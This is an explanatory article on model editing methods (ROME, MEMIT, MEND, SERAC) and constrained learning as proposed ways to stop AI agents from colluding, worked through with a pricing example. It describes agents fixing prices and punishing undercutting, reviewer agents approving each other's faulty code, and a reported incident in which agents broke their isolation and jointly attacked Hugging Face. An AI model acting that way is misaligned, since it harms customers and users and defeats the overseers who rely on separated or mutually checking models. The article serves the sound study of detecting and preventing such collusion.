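# Model editing and constrained learning as ways to shape what AI agents learn and do

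## What can be changed in an AI agent, and why do it to prevent collusion?

Model editing and constrained learning are machine learning techniques for controlling what an AI system does. Model editing alters a trained neural network's stored numbers or internal activity to change chosen responses while leaving the rest as they were. Constrained learning trains a system to pursue a reward while keeping a separately measured quantity under a limit. Researchers developed both for single systems, editing mainly to correct a model's mistakes and constrained learning mainly to keep robots and similar machines within safety limits. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggested also using them to stop AI agents from colluding with one another.

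Suppose two online shops, A and B, sell the same kettle, and each uses an AI agent to set its price. An agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses actions and receives consequences. Every morning, shop A's agent observes yesterday's prices and the shop's own sales, then sets a price for the day. Its policy is the rule that turns those observations into a price. In modern systems, the policy is contained in a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. While the network processes a particular input, such as a price cut by shop B, it computes temporary internal numbers called activations.

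Shop A's agent got its policy through reinforcement learning. It tried prices and received a numerical reward after each one, here the day's profit, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make the more profitable prices more likely. Shop B uses a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. A language model becomes an agent when software around it feeds it observations, carries out the actions it writes, and stores notes or records of earlier steps as memory. Its weights usually stay fixed while it works, but Shop B's agent can still get better at pricing because the text it reads each day includes the previous day's results.

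### Three places to intervene

Suppose that after some months both kettles cost 30 euros, when competition would have kept them at 22, and the company running the marketplace wants to stop this.

One way to try to prevent collusion is to change the situation the agents learn from: what they see, what they can do, and what earns them a reward. For two shops that use pricing agents, this could mean hiding each shop's prices from the other or allowing only a few widely spaced prices. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Cartea and colleagues in which a coarser grid of prices obstructed collusion. Regulators make similar changes in human markets. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container shipping companies used public announcements to signal coming price rises, until the European Commission made them stop publishing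 such non-binding intentions.

Another option is to change how the agents learn. Whoever controls the learning algorithm, the procedure by which experience changes later behaviour, can build a condition into it, as constrained learning does. A constrained version of shop A's agent would still pursue profit, but its training would also track a second quantity, perhaps the gap between its price and the competitive price, and would correct the policy whenever the average of that quantity exceeded a set limit. Constrained policy optimisation is the best-known algorithm of this type.

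Another option is model editing, which changes what an agent has already learnt and leaves the market and the training alone. If shop A's network responds to every rival's price cut with a week of ruinously low prices, an editor would try to find what in the network produces that response and change it, hoping to keep ordinary pricing intact.

With language models, the way an agent learns and what it has learnt are harder to keep apart. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a paper on spotting collusion from models' internal activity, describes a language-model agent as a function

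$$y = f(h;\, z)$$

where $y$ is the text the agent produces, $h$ is the context it has accumulated (instructions, observations, messages, its own earlier outputs) and $z$ stands for the frozen weights. Everything the agent learns on the job enters through $h$. But $z$ determines what the agent makes of $h$, so the weights also do the work of a learning algorithm. Say shop B's notes record that it cut its price on Monday and that shop A undercut it for the rest of the week. With one set of weights the agent might conclude that price cuts never pay; with another, that shop A can't afford to keep this up and the cut is worth repeating. So an edit to the weights can change what the agent learns from tomorrow's feedback as well as how it responds today, and an editor who checks only today's responses could miss that. The edit also leaves the notes where they were. If shop B's restraint rests partly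 on what it wrote down last month, it will read the same notes again tomorrow.

### The proposal and its limits

In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although nobody wanted them to. They devote one paragraph to remedies for collusion, noting that few researchers have proposed any and that the existing work covers a narrow range of economic settings. Most of the paragraph concerns changes to the agents' situation, but they add that it "may also be feasible to intervene on the learning algorithms and agent strategies themselves". Their examples are model editing (Sinitsin et al., 2020; Mitchell et al., 2022) and constrained learning (Achiam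 et al., 2017).

Hammond and colleagues' proposal consists of that one sentence. They ran no experiment on it, and they don't say which part of a network an editor should change or what quantity a constraint should limit. The works they cite are about improving a single network or training a single agent, so those works offer no evidence about groups of agents.

According to the same report's discussion of conflict, an intervention that modifies agents' objectives, or that needs every agent to use the same learning algorithm, is unlikely to help if private, self-interested actors build the agents independently. This seems to apply to collusion too, maybe more strongly. Both shops profit from the 30-euro kettle, so neither has a reason to pay for an edit that would lower the price. A legislator, the marketplace, or a developer that supplies both shops would have to require it.

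The obstacle mostly disappears when one organisation runs all the agents. In July 2026, the AI developer OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had made contact through an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had access to the weights and training of every agent involved. But it is unlikely to have wanted to remove cooperation altogether, because it also trains and deploys agents that communicate on shared tasks, and it does not consider such communication a problem in itself (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

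### What counts as collusion

Any remedy therefore needs a way to tell unwanted coordination from useful coordination. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, without specifying who must object to it. The forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that everyday usage is no stricter. In its example, friends who secretly plan a surprise party have not "colluded", unless perhaps the guest of honour hates the party.

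Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues defined collusion more exactly in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). People commonly take collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at somebody else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the benefit at others' expense. They drop secrecy because the harm is the same when agents act in the open, and they drop intention because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have any.

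Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, in which several players act over a series of steps, each sees only part of what is going on, and each collects rewards along the way. A joint policy $\pi$ is a set of policies, one per player. Write $U^k(\pi)$ for the total reward that player $k$ can expect under it, with later rewards counting for less. A joint policy $\pi'$ is then weakly collusive relative to a baseline $\pi$ if there are at least two colluders $C$ and at least one victim in a separate group $V$, such that

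$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \ \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \ \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

Strong collusion also requires that $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own policy.

Suppose each shop earns 100 euros a day when kettles cost 22 euros and 140 euros a day when they cost 30. If we count the customers as a player, the 30-euro policies are weakly collusive relative to the 22-euro ones, because the higher price makes both shops better off and the customers worse off. Whether policies count as collusive therefore depends on the chosen baseline. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had language models play four-player games in which they were offered secret tools, such as a private message channel for two of the players. Their baseline was the same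 games without the tools. They test only for weak collusion, because language models do not necessarily play equilibria and they did not try to determine whether these models do.

Much of the coordination that people want passes the test easily. When two self-driving cars meet at a junction and one waits, both avoid a crash and nobody else loses anything. Teamwork is harder to classify, because two delivery robots of one firm that learn to divide up their routes may take customers from a rival firm. The robots then gain at the rival's expense, and the inequalities hold just as they do for a price cartel. The two cases differ because market rules allow a firm to win customers with better service but forbid it to fix prices with a competitor. Idowu and colleagues accordingly give the usual definition of collusion as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules or norms, for an advantage at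 others' expense. They call the difficulty of drawing this line the boundary problem, and warn that overly aggressive penalties on coordination would make agents too cautious to cooperate where cooperation is legitimate. An edit that weakened cooperation in general would presumably have the same effect.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* raises further objections to the formal definition. One is that the definition assumes a known utility for every agent, but it is unclear whether language models have coherent utilities. This hardly matters for shop A, because its reward is profit, which anyone can observe. For language models, an outsider has to supply the score, as Zeng and Rudzicz do with points in a game. A more serious objection is that the victim may be outside the game. Hugging Face was not a player in OpenAI's tests, and the attackers did not benefit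 either, since OpenAI found that their effort did not improve their scores. Read strictly, the definition therefore does not cover the July incident, although the agents had plainly broken the limits set for them. A workable definition has to include both coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of others and coordination that breaks the rules they were given.

### Two hard cases

The two shops might both charge 30 euros without ever exchanging a message. This may be innocent if the wholesale price of kettles has gone up, because the Nash price, at which neither seller gains by changing its own price alone, may itself be 30. The shops then earn nothing beyond the competitive level. If costs have not moved and 30 is well above the Nash price, the inequalities hold, and the shops are colluding under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition even without messages. Economists call this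 tacit collusion. But the paper on interpretability requires colluding agents to communicate, "whether explicitly or implicitly", so under its definition the shops are colluding only if a price can be a message. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion will survive among agents whose communication looks so unlike that of people.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion without reference to messages between sellers. An outcome is collusive if the sellers earn more than at the Nash price, a third party is worse off than at that price, and the sellers' policies punish whichever of them deviates. An auditor could check for this by forcing shop A's price down for a day and watching shop B. If B cuts its own price for a week and then gradually returns to 30, the threat of retaliation is probably what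 keeps the price up, and pricing experiments have found agents that behave this way. Two sellers that stay at 30 only because neither ever tried a lower price would count as weakly collusive but would not meet this stricter test. Customers pay the same in both cases, but only a retaliating seller has a specific response that one could try to remove by editing the model.

The other case involves no market. Two coding agents on the same team review each other's work before it goes to the user, and each earns a reward for work that passes. If both approve everything without reading it, both gain and the user gets faulty code. Hammond and colleagues count this as collusion even where the agents' interests never conflicted, because the agents are jointly misaligned with what people want from them. The problem also matters beyond software, since several proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely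 on one model to check another, and they work only if the checker does not collude with the model it checks. The Nash price cannot serve as a baseline here. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents in which some form a coalition with its own aims, and measures collusion by how far the outcome falls short of the best that full cooperation could have achieved.

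A shortfall can also occur without collusion. Two copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same bugs, so each may approve the other's bad code after an honest reading. The user loses and both agents are rewarded, just as if they had traded favours. One way to tell the difference would be to give a reviewer the same faulty code under its partner's name and under a stranger's, and see whether it approves the partner's more often. If it treats both alike, the team needs a better reviewer, and a constraint on how often the agents approve each other's work would mostly cause them to reject good code.

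## How does model editing change a network's weights?

Before anyone can edit shop A's pricing agent, they have to decide which of its responses should change and what should replace them. Everything else the agent does should stay as it was. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, write this as an optimisation problem. If $f$ is the original model, $f^*$ the edited one, $\mathcal{X}_e$ the set of inputs that the edit targets and $y^*$ the desired output for an input $x$ in that set, the editor looks for

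$$\min_{f^*}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_e}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f^*(x),\, y^*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^*(x) = f(x)\ \text{ for every } x \notin \mathcal{X}_e.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, a number that grows as an output gets further from the desired one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the targeted inputs.

In practice, an edit to the weights rarely meets that condition exactly. In most networks every output depends on all the weights (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020, *Editable Neural Networks*), so a change made for one input tends to alter the outputs for others. Because there are far too many other inputs to check, researchers judge edits on samples. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies three tests, illustrated with a language model trained in 2019 that still names Theresa May as Britain's prime minister after Boris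 Johnson has replaced her. The edit is reliable if the model now answers "Boris Johnson" to the exact question used for the edit. It has generality if the model also gives that answer to rephrasings such as "Who is the UK PM?". It has locality if answers to unrelated questions, such as one about Messi's football club, stay the same.

For locality, the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities $p(y)$ that the original model gives to each possible answer and the probabilities $q(y)$ that the edited model gives:

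$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The divergence between the original and edited models' outputs is zero when they agree completely and grows as they differ. An edit is local if the average divergence over unrelated inputs is small.

The result of a locality test depends heavily on which unrelated inputs the tester picks. When Mitchell and colleagues corrected a model's answer about the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also began to name him as vice-president. A test question about football would not have revealed this error. For shop A's agent, a reliable edit changes the response to the price cut in the editor's example, and a general one also covers cuts of other sizes on other days. An easy locality test would use a day with no price cut, while a harder one would use a cut that shop B makes after the wholesale price falls, because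 shop A ought to match that cut.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) lists weight editing alongside optimising a model's input and intervening on its activations. Steering vectors intervene on activations by adding a fixed direction to them. Most of the methods that Hammond and colleagues had in mind for collusion change the weights, though, and differ mainly in how they look for a change that is both general and local.

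### Preparing the network in advance

The obvious way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on the corrected example. Fine-tuning computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and then shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. After a few steps, the new answer becomes the most probable one. But fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit. The model may give the new answer to the original wording but not to rephrasings, and its answers to other questions may change too.

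Sinitsin and colleagues, who introduced the editing problem in roughly this form, proposed training a network from the start so that a few gradient steps would correct a mistake with little effect on its other outputs. They had considered two simpler remedies, but retraining on the original data plus the corrected example takes too much computation, and a lookup table that overrides the model on known mistakes fails on a new photo of the same object from another angle.

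In their method, called Editable Training, each edit has a goal of the form $l_e(\theta) \le 0$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For a network that assigns labels to images,

$$l_e(\theta) = \max_{y}\,\log p(y \mid x, \theta) - \log p(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x, \theta),$$

which is the gap between the network's favourite label for image $x$ and the label $y_{\text{ref}}$ that the editor wants. The gap closes exactly when the wanted label comes out on top. The editor, $\mathrm{Edit}(\theta)$, takes gradient steps until that happens, up to some maximum number. Training then minimises

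$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}}(\theta) \;+\; c_{\text{edit}}\,\max\!\big(0,\; l_e(\mathrm{Edit}(\theta))\big) \;+\; c_{\text{loc}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, \mathrm{Edit}(\theta))\big).$$

The first term in the loss measures performance on the network's ordinary task. The second penalises edits that fail within the permitted number of steps, and the third penalises edits that change other predictions. At each training step, the procedure makes a trial edit, measures whether it worked and how much it changed other predictions, then adjusts the pre-edit weights so that similar edits go better in future.

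Sinitsin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They made 1,000 separate edits, each giving one test picture a random label, and measured the change in error rate on the whole test set, which they called drawdown. In an ordinarily trained network, plain gradient descent caused an average drawdown of 3.8 percentage points. A better gradient method, confined to one block of layers, reduced this to 1.77 without special training. Editable Training halved it again, to 0.86, and left the network's normal error rate at about 6.3%. Increasing $c_{\text{loc}}$ tenfold reduced drawdown only to 0.65 and raised the normal error rate to 7.19%. Making edits more local therefore raises the normal error rate once the network runs short of spare capacity, though on this task most of the reduction in drawdown came with little increase in error.

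The researchers tested generality, although their formal requirements listed efficiency instead. They edited a network to change its labels for photographs that are unusually hard for networks to classify, then showed it the most similar image from another set. The edited network gave the new label 86.7% of the time, which is desirable only if the similar image shows the same thing.

The method's main drawback is that someone has to prepare the network before a mistake turns up. This can also be done after the original training. Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned existing image networks for editability in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. But the preparation changes the model, and the memory it requires grows quickly with the model's size. Mitchell and colleagues could not run it on their largest language models.

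### Training a second network to make the edit

MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, leaves the original model unchanged until an edit is needed. It trains small additional networks to turn the raw fine-tuning gradient into a better change to the weights. But a layer's weights form a matrix $W$ with perhaps 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so its gradient has 100 million entries, and a network that took all of them as input would be enormous.

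The gradient has a structure that avoids this. A layer takes in a list of numbers, the vector $u$, and puts out $Wu$. Let $\delta$ be the vector that records how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of that output. Then the gradient for the whole matrix is

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \delta\, u^{\top},$$

a grid whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is simply $\delta_i$ times $u_j$. Mathematicians call a matrix of this kind rank-one. All 100 million entries follow from the 20,000 numbers in $\delta$ and $u$. With text, each token (a word or piece of a word) contributes one such product and the gradient is their sum, so MEND can process the tokens one at a time. Its editor network takes $u$ and $\delta$, produces altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$, and sets the new weights to

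$$\tilde W = W - \alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top},$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that it also learns.

To train the editor, Mitchell and colleagues apply an example edit, then measure the probability that the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question and the KL divergence on an unrelated input. Ordinary fine-tuning uses no such information about which inputs the edit should affect. On GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, MEND's edits succeeded 88% of the time, against 80% for fine-tuning, and did about a quarter as much damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. The advantage was smaller on an 11-billion-weight question-answering model, at 89% against 87%. MEND makes several edits at once by adding up the separate changes, which interfere with each other. On a smaller model, success fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125.

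MEND learns from the example edits which inputs call for the same correction. For facts, a program can generate rephrasings of a question by translating it into another language and back. A developer who wanted to use MEND on a pricing agent would need many examples of corrected pricing decisions, each with a list of situations that call for the same correction. Whoever wrote that list would already have decided much of what the edit should do.

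### Keeping corrections outside the weights

Mitchell and some of the same colleagues later abandoned gradients. In Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, the method, SERAC, stores each correction as text and leaves the weights of the original model alone. A classifier estimates the probability $g(z, x)$ that a new input $x$ falls within the scope of a stored correction $z$. If $z^*$ is the correction with the highest probability, the system's output is

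$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5,\\[2pt] f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is a second, usually smaller model that answers using both the correction and the input. When no stored correction applies, the original model answers.

This separates deciding when to change an answer from deciding what to change it to. On a set of questions that included difficult neighbours and logical consequences of the edits, SERAC succeeded on 91% of the targeted inputs and altered 3% of the others, while MEND succeeded on 48% and altered 26%. SERAC could handle 75 corrections with almost no decline. A correction can also be a general instruction. When Mitchell and colleagues instructed a small chat model that its sentiment about bananas should be negative, its replies changed from expressing love for bananas to describing them as too sweet.

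Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier. It recognised 85.5% of the difficult inputs that a correction should have covered, while the second model answered 98.7% correctly. When the classifier misses an input, the original model responds without any correction. A marketplace could put such a filter around shop B's language-model agent without seeing its weights, but the agent would retain whatever it had learnt about keeping prices high.

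*Transformer-Patcher* (2023) places a similar switch inside the network by adding one neuron to the last layer for each mistake. The neuron's activation is $\mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$, where $q$ is the network's internal representation of the input, and $k_p$ and $b_p$ are new weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the neuron responds to the mistaken input but its activation stays below a threshold on a stored set of irrelevant inputs. The existing weights don't change.

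### A layer as a memory

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a language model stores a fact, then calculated the weight change directly. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), does not require preparing the network or training an editor.

Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It is a transformer, a type of model made of layers that each have an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. To find out which of these parts matter, they used a procedure they call causal tracing. They first ran the model normally and recorded its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle" to obscure the subject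 of the sentence. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its value from the normal run, and checked whether the model produced "Seattle" again.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by almost 9 percentage points. The feed-forward modules accounted for much more of the effect at that position than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules receive a representation of the subject and output facts about it.

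The edit targets the second weight matrix of one such module, again written $W$. It receives a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector $v$, the value, which represents what the model knows about it. Suppose that training has stored many pairs in this way. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. The derivation assumes that $W$ is already the best possible fit to those pairs, in the sense that it minimises the total squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

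$$WC = VK^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } C = KK^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ measures how large the stored keys' components are in each input direction. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learnt in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ by running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model.

The new matrix $W'$ has to return a new value $v$ for one chosen key $k$, while still fitting the old pairs as well as it can. Write $\Delta = W' - W$ for the change. Because $W$ was the best fit, the error on the old pairs splits into two parts,

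$$\lVert W'K - V\rVert^2 = \lVert WK - V\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2,$$

and only the second part depends on the edit. It is the total squared amount by which the layer's outputs for the old keys move. The task is therefore to make $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$ as small as possible subject to $\Delta k = r$, where

$$r = v - Wk$$

is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. Introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each number in the output, to enforce the condition:

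$$\tfrac12\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\Delta k - r).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero gives $\Delta C = \Lambda k^{\top}$. If $C$ has an inverse, then $\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$, because $C$ is symmetric. Putting this back into $\Delta k = r$ gives $\Lambda = r/(k^{\top}C^{-1}k)$, and so

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The column $r$ determines what the edit adds to the layer's output, and the row $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$ determines how strongly each input triggers that addition. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the edit less sensitive to directions that the old keys use a lot. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the key $k$ produces exactly $v$.

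For example, let the layer have two inputs and two outputs, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input unchanged. Suppose the sample of old inputs contained $(1, 0)$ four times and $(0, 1)$ once, which makes $C$ a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The editor wants the layer to return $v = (1, 2)$ for the key $k = (1, 1)$, instead of the current $(1, 1)$.

The gap is $r = (0, 1)$, so only the second row of $W$ has to change. Next, $C^{-1}k = (0.25,\, 1)$ and $k^{\top}C^{-1}k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25$. Dividing one by the other gives $(0.2,\, 0.8)$, and the result is

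$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $(1,1)$ gives $(1, 2)$, as requested. An editor who ignored $C$ would have split the change evenly and added $(0.5,\, 0.5)$ to the second row, which also satisfies the request. But the common input $(1, 0)$ would then return $(1,\, 0.5)$, whereas it returns $(1,\, 0.2)$ after the ROME edit. ROME has a larger error on the rare input $(0, 1)$, 0.8 compared with 0.5. Weighted by how often each input occurred, the total squared error is $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$ with ROME and $4 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$ without $C$.

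In a real model, the editor also has to find $k$ and $v$. For the key, Meng and colleagues place the subject's name after 50 short random passages and average the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. For the value, they use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new fact. They penalize changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a" so that it still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The weights stay fixed during this search, which determines much of what the edit means. The formula then changes $W$ to store the result.

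Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements that the model had considered unlikely, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. They checked the statement itself, paraphrases of it, and similar subjects for which the original answer should have survived. These are their results for GPT-2 XL, as the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the right answer after the edit:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
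|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Nearly every method passes the reliability test. Fine-tuning generalises but damages neighbouring facts, and adding the cap protects those facts but reduces generality. ROME did well on both, although volunteers who compared its text with the capped model's found it somewhat less fluent. An edit to what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, because that question starts from a different subject and so from a different key.

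The change this formula makes is one column times one row, so it is a rank-one matrix, like MEND's gradient for a single token. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to help identify which layer someone has edited. With access to the weights, an authority that had ordered an edit to a pricing agent could perhaps check in a similar way that the edit was still in place.

### Many edits at once

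ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the difference between the two compactly: ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT treats the new pairs like the old ones and minimises the squared error over all of them together. If $K_1$ holds the new keys as columns and $R$ the corresponding gaps, the change to a layer is

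$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,\big(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ plays the part of $C$, multiplied by a factor that sets how much the old knowledge counts against the new.

In the two-input example, with $C_0$ equal to the same diagonal matrix, MEMIT would add about $(0.11,\, 0.44)$ to the second row. This change has the same direction as ROME's but a little over half the length, so the key $(1, 1)$ would return $(1,\, 1.56)$ instead of the $(1, 2)$ the editor wanted. The edit to a single layer is thus a compromise between storing new associations and preserving old ones. *CaseEdit* (2025) gives a simpler version of the objective, which penalises the size of the weight change. This treats every input direction as equally important, as the editor who ignored $C$ did.

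MEMIT also spreads the changes over several layers, because smaller changes to each layer tend to do less harm. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the activation that layer 8 should hold for each new fact. Then it edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between layer 8's current activation and this target, measures the remaining difference, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of it, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. It must measure again after each edit because changing one layer alters the inputs to all the later ones.

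After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts from a question-answering collection into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases and for 89.7% of paraphrases. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.6%. Ten thousand successive ROME edits reached only 21%, less than the 26.4% measured before any editing, and almost wiped out the model's accuracy on unrelated facts. MEMIT clearly did best, but the locality test was easy because it used unrelated facts chosen at random. Meng and colleagues had warned in their work on ROME that such questions are a poor way to detect damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that MEMIT edits also increasingly affect other facts when made one after another.

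AlphaEdit goes further in protecting what is already there. ROME and MEMIT keep the disturbance to old outputs small, and AlphaEdit tries to make it zero, by projecting the change into the null space of the stored keys, the set of input directions that none of them uses. Let $P$ be the matrix that removes every used direction from a vector, so that $PK = 0$. Then for any change $\Delta$ at all,

$$(W + \Delta P)K = WK,$$

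and every old key returns what it returned before. Suppose the sample in the worked example had contained only $(1, 0)$, so that $C$ had entries 4 and 0. The second direction would be free, the edit would add $(0, 1)$ to the second row, and $(1, 1)$ would return $(1, 2)$ while $(1, 0)$ stayed exactly as it was. ROME's formula approaches the same answer as the second entry of $C$ shrinks towards zero.

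ROME's derivation requires $C$ to be invertible. In a real layer, this means that the old keys use every direction at least a little, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. A null-space method therefore has to treat directions that the old keys barely use as free, which makes its guarantee approximate. If the new key lies entirely in directions that the old keys use, such as $(1, 0)$ here, projection removes all of it and the method cannot make the edit. Changing the output for that key also changes the outputs for some old keys.

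### One key and one value

For an agent, the choice of $C$ matters. A sample of Wikipedia is a reasonable guide to what a general language model should remember, but shop A's agent has only seen market data. If both kettles have cost 30 euros for months, nearly all of those data describe 30-euro days, and price cuts are rare. The formula would then protect the agent's response to 30-euro days most strongly. This helps an editor who wants to remove only the punishment for price cuts, but it hinders one who wants to lower the 30-euro price itself, because the formula treats the collusive price as the agent's best-established knowledge.

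A more basic assumption is that the behaviour fits into one key with one desired value. The location of the Space Needle fits because the sentence has a subject whose last token identifies what to look up. Researchers have extended this format to conduct. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, takes its key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. Huang and colleagues replace the subject with a whole moral scenario and the fact with the agent's behaviour. In both cases, each edit concerns one described action or situation, and someone has to know the right response to it.

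A pricing strategy is a rule that covers many situations. Suppose each of two shops can choose among 15 prices and shop A's agent looks only at the two prices from yesterday. There are then 225 situations, which is well within MEMIT's capacity. But an editor who supplied the correct price for all 225 would have written a complete pricing policy, and could install it directly instead of editing the network. If the agent looks back over a week, as it must to punish a price cut for several days, there are about $3 \times 10^{16}$ possible histories. The editor can then supply only a few examples and has to hope that the edit generalises to the rest.

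If some layer of the network represents "shop B has undercut us" in much the same way whatever the prices and the day, that representation could serve as a single key, and one edit could weaken the agent's response in all those cases. If the network handles large cuts, small cuts and the third day of a price war through different activations, editing the response to one leaves the others unchanged. We can't tell from the derivation which is true of a given agent. Causal tracing could help us find out, using shop B's price in place of the subject's name. But Meng and colleagues used it only on facts about named subjects, and they note that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

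## What are weight edits used for, and do they last?

Researchers mostly edit models to correct facts, because models go out of date and retraining them is expensive. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the editing method ROME to correct the language model Llama-3-8b on questions it had answered wrongly, and the edited model then got 69% of them right.

Researchers also edit models to make their output less toxic or less biased. Toxicity and bias show up in many different answers, so they have no single subject that could serve as a key. Nosrati and colleagues list parameter editing as one way to steer a model's output away from undesired meanings, and Yang and colleagues mention earlier work on reducing bias and protecting private data.

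Weight edits are also used for unlearning, which means changing a model so that it loses some knowledge or skill, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a model that could do arithmetic and trained it to be as uncertain as possible about multiplication and division. Its accuracy fell to 1.3% on those problems but was still 80% on addition and subtraction. Most unlearning methods fine-tune the weights instead of calculating a change from keys and values, but they have the same aim as other edits.

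It is unclear how much of this has reached products. Yang and colleagues described the effectiveness of editing in real-world applications as unexplored. They tested open models with seven or eight billion weights, and Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested models with up to 14 billion in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*. Neither study examined a commercial system that relies on edits.

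### Tests closer to real use

Yang and colleagues took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct each of three models on the questions it had got wrong. They made each edit separately on the original model. The edits succeeded 96% of the time on the tests used in earlier papers, but 39% of the time when the models answered as they normally would.

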